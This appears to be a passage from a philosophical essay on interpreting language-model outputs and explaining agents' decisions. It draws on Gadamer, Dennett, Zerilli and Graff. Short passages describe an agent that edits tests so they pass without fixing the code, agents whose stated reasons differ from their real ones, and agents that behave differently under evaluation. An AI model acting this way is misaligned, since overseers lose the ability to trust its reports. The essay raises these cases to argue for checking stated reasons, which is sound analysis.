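Other recent work gives the model a larger role. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science and Humanities* (2026) describes a model as interpreting through its own horizon, made of the statistical regularities in its training text instead of lived experience. It calls this a "distorted analogue" of Gadamer's idea that history shapes every interpreter's outlook. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) likewise presents situatedness, plurality and ambiguity as challenges for generative AI itself. It argues that every interpretation takes some point of view, but that chatbots' interfaces often present the model as if it had none.

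These works differ from Razeghi's less over what models do than over what to call it. A reply that treats "animals" as including fish reflects one of several possible readings, and something in the model's training or instructions led to that one. Models interpret if interpreting requires no more than this, but nothing in the goldfish exchange suggests that the model took up the text's question as its own, which Ricoeur's last step also requires. Razeghi's vocabulary has the practical advantage of making clear who is responsible for the decision. The other vocabulary is a reminder to the tenant that the reply has a slant and that she should find out what it is.

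### Explaining a decision by its reasons

Hermeneutics deals with actions as well as texts, and people often explain an action by giving the agent's reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways of predicting what something will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we predict from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, we predict from the purpose of its parts, as when we consult a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what it ought to, given its beliefs and desires.

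Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Trying to predict its moves by calculating the flow of electrons through its circuits would be hopeless. But if we suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position, we can rank its 20 or 30 legal moves and expect it to choose one of the top few. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

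Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, uses this idea to defend simplified explanations of opaque models. When a council bans tall buildings, we ask for the two or three considerations that influenced the councillors, such as a wish to protect a park, rather than for scans of their brains. He argues that if such reasons are enough for assessing a human decision, they should normally be enough when a machine decides instead. He doesn't claim that networks literally have beliefs, only that something plays a similar role.

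One of Zerilli's examples is a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Suppose that, among other things, it has learned to rate people as high-risk if their offence scores above 8 for seriousness and they are over 21. Anyone who knows its rules can predict that it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 as low-risk. Zerilli requires this predictive success because citing a reason is worthwhile only if the reason was operative, meaning that we could reliably predict the same outcome from it "if events were replayed". He likewise says that the classifier that mistook huskies for wolves "believed" that snow indicates a wolf, and that once we know this, we know its decision was unjustified.

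Graff (2025) replies in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that such systems fit neither of the main philosophical accounts of reasons, which roughly follow the division between Davidson and von Wright. If reasons are causes, it is unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to treating something as a reason for a decision. If giving a reason means showing why the decision seemed good to the agent, the agent must have concerns that we can recognise, and the explainer must be able to answer further questions about them. When someone asks why the classifier associates snow with wolves, the only answer is that the training photographs of wolves had snow in them. That explains the association, but not why the decision would seem good from the classifier's perspective.

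Zerilli could answer that prediction is all he needs. But he also says that an explanation without beliefs or desires would do just as well if it were equally short and accurate. He therefore seems to concede that the language of reasons is optional for a simple classifier.

### A loan classifier and an agent

The loan model that multiplies income by years in the job can also be described in the language of reasons. Someone might say that it refused the applicant because it believed that people with her income and job history often fail to repay, and it wanted to avoid bad loans. The belief only restates, less exactly, what her score depended on. Assuming the desire does lead to new predictions, but some are wrong. An applicant who earns £1 million and started her job last week scores 100 × 0 = 0, so the model refuses her, although a lender who wanted to avoid bad loans would probably lend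 to her. We could say instead that the model wants only to give the scores it has learned to give. Zerilli accepts that the goals of such systems are close to trivial, but then we can predict nothing from the desire that we couldn't predict from the formula.

With a language-model agent, however, explanation by reasons predicts something that the simpler methods don't, as it did with the chess computer. Such an agent is a language model that runs repeatedly, with access to tools such as a web browser, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy the cheapest train ticket that will get her to Leeds by noon. If one website is down, it tries another. If the cheapest ticket sells out, it looks for the next cheapest. Nobody could list all the obstacles in advance, and a formula fitted to the agent's past clicks would be useless on a website it had never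 visited. But we can predict what it will do in all these situations by assuming that it is trying to get her a cheap ticket.

It can also mislead in at least three ways. First, we may attribute the wrong goal. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests. As long as the agent repairs the program, "it wants the program to work" and "it wants the tests to pass" predict the same behaviour. The predictions differ when the agent has permission to edit the tests, because it could then get the program to pass without repairing it.

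Secondly, the intentional stance assumes that the system acts sensibly on what it believes. In Mancoridis and colleagues' study, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but failed to follow it, so we would have been wrong to predict its verse from its explanation. Such a prediction is much safer with a person.

Third, Zerilli assumes that machine-learning systems have no ulterior motives, unlike a parole officer who hides his connection with a prisoner. This is reasonable for the supervised classifiers he was writing about, which have no aim apart from producing a score. The assumption isn't safe for an agent that can write one reason and act on another, and models' written reasoning has already been found to omit hints that changed their answers. Explanation by reasons is therefore most useful for such agents, but their stated reasons also need the most checking.

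### Author, answerability and tradition

The comparison between machines and human beings fails in three respects, even where people can usefully read a machine's output as a text or explain a run as an action.

If a sentence in a friend's letter is unclear, there is usually a fact about what he meant, even if nobody can discover it. There may be no such fact about a model's sentence. Razeghi points out that developers, training texts and design choices all contribute to it, and none of them intended it. People do interpret many texts without relying on a single author's intention. Hundreds of legislators may vote for a statute with different ideas of what it means, and nobody knows who first told the story of Oedipus. A model's output can be interpreted in this way when a reader can check it against something else, as the tenant can check a summary of her lease. This works less well for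 apologies and condolences, which are worth little unless somebody means them. A man who signs and sends a condolence letter written by a model can supply the missing intention, but his friend is then trying to understand him rather than the model.

The second failure is that a model isn't accountable for its output. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies a standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that people who give reasons take on commitments and must repair or withdraw one if they have said incompatible things. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* adds that people who give a reason often then regulate themselves so that it becomes true of them. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that he refused her because she has been in her job for less than four years. Even if he was really in a bad mood, he now has a reason to apply the four-year rule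 to the next applicant. The shoppers who said they had chosen stockings for the knit may have paid more attention to the knit next time. A person's reason is partly a commitment about the future, whereas a LIME explanation of a score changes nothing in the model. This difference weakens the argument that people's reasons are no better than a machine's because both can be inaccurate reports of what happened.

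Language models complicate this a little, because what a model has already written in a conversation is part of the input for its next reply. It may therefore keep to a reason, or withdraw it when a user objects, but it usually starts the next conversation without any record of the first. The best reply is that an organisation can take on the commitment instead. A bank can adopt the stated reason as its policy, test later decisions against it and correct the model when they don't match. That would give applicants much of what they need, but the bank would be answerable instead of the model, and somebody there would have to do the checking.

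The third failure concerns tradition. Pinell, whom Razeghi also discusses, draws on Gadamer to argue that language models lack a community of discourse, a historical tradition and a grounding in the world. Put so strongly, this is doubtful, because the models learned from texts in many traditions, including those of their readers. The more exact problem is that a reader and a model have no *agreed* tradition. A reader of a medieval monk's chronicle knows roughly which assumptions to expect, but a model's reply about a statute may mix several countries' laws and several theories of how to read statutes without showing which it used. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science and Humanities* notes that the languages and populations in the training data also affect the balance of this mixture.

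As a remedy, Razeghi proposes an "artificial horizon", a written specification that sets out for the system and its users which sources count, which assumptions apply and who may change them. For a legal assistant, it might name the jurisdiction, the period and a default approach, such as reading statutes by their wording or by their purpose. Users should be able to switch to another horizon and compare the answers. This is a sensible way to reach the missing agreement, but displaying a horizon doesn't prove that the system followed it, because the model still has everything else it learned in training. If a lawyer switches from wording to purpose and gets the same answer to every disputed question, she should suspect that the stated horizon has little effect.

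An artificial horizon also leaves out part of what Gadamer meant. When a reader understands a text, her own outlook may change. A model can adjust its replies during a conversation, but ordinary conversations don't change its parameters as they happen. Razeghi worries about a similar problem on an institutional scale, where one early choice of sources and values may become so fixed that people mistake it for a tradition. Traditions change partly because the people in them argue with one another, but a specification doesn't change unless someone decides to revise it.

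### Replaying the run

Interpreters of machines have one advantage over historians, because engineers can often restore an agent to its starting point, change one thing and run it again. They can therefore carry out the kind of replay that Zerilli offers as a thought experiment. Historians can't rerun the battle of Marathon. Similarly, if Weber's woodcutter was angry as well as short of firewood, nobody can replay the scene without his anger to see whether he would still have chopped the log.

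Suppose a company's billing agent is instructed not to send reminders on Sundays or to customers who have disputed a bill. One Sunday it holds back a reminder to a customer with a disputed bill, and writes that it did so because of the dispute. Either reason would make sense of this. An engineer can rerun the case with the date changed to Monday, and then with the original date but no dispute, several times each because the results may vary. If the agent sends the reminder on Monday despite the dispute, the dispute wasn't enough to stop it, and the agent's explanation was wrong or at least misleading. If it holds back in both cases, either reason is enough on its own, and the engineer can't tell from these runs which one it acted on that Sunday. She might learn more by altering the activations inside the model, a kind of intervention nobody can make on a historical figure. But that requires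 an account of what those activations represent, and Méloux and colleagues found that even a tiny network can support many such accounts.

The method also works for the goals that people attribute to agents. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent is trying to make a program work or only to pass the tests can give it editable tests and see what it does. The result could still be misleading if the agent behaves differently in situations that look like evaluations. Also, only people with access to the model can use the method. A customer who receives a reminder can't rerun the model, and a company may replace it before anyone investigates.

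Repeated runs are less useful for understanding texts. A reader of the story about the widow could ask the model to write the ending a hundred times. If the husband's death was a secret in 90 of them, she would know that the model tends to continue the story that way. On Dilthey's view, this wouldn't help, because a tendency isn't an experience. On Ricoeur's view, it wouldn't settle what the story means either, since even an author's plans don't. The reader would have to reread her version and see whether the second plate makes better sense as grief or as deception.
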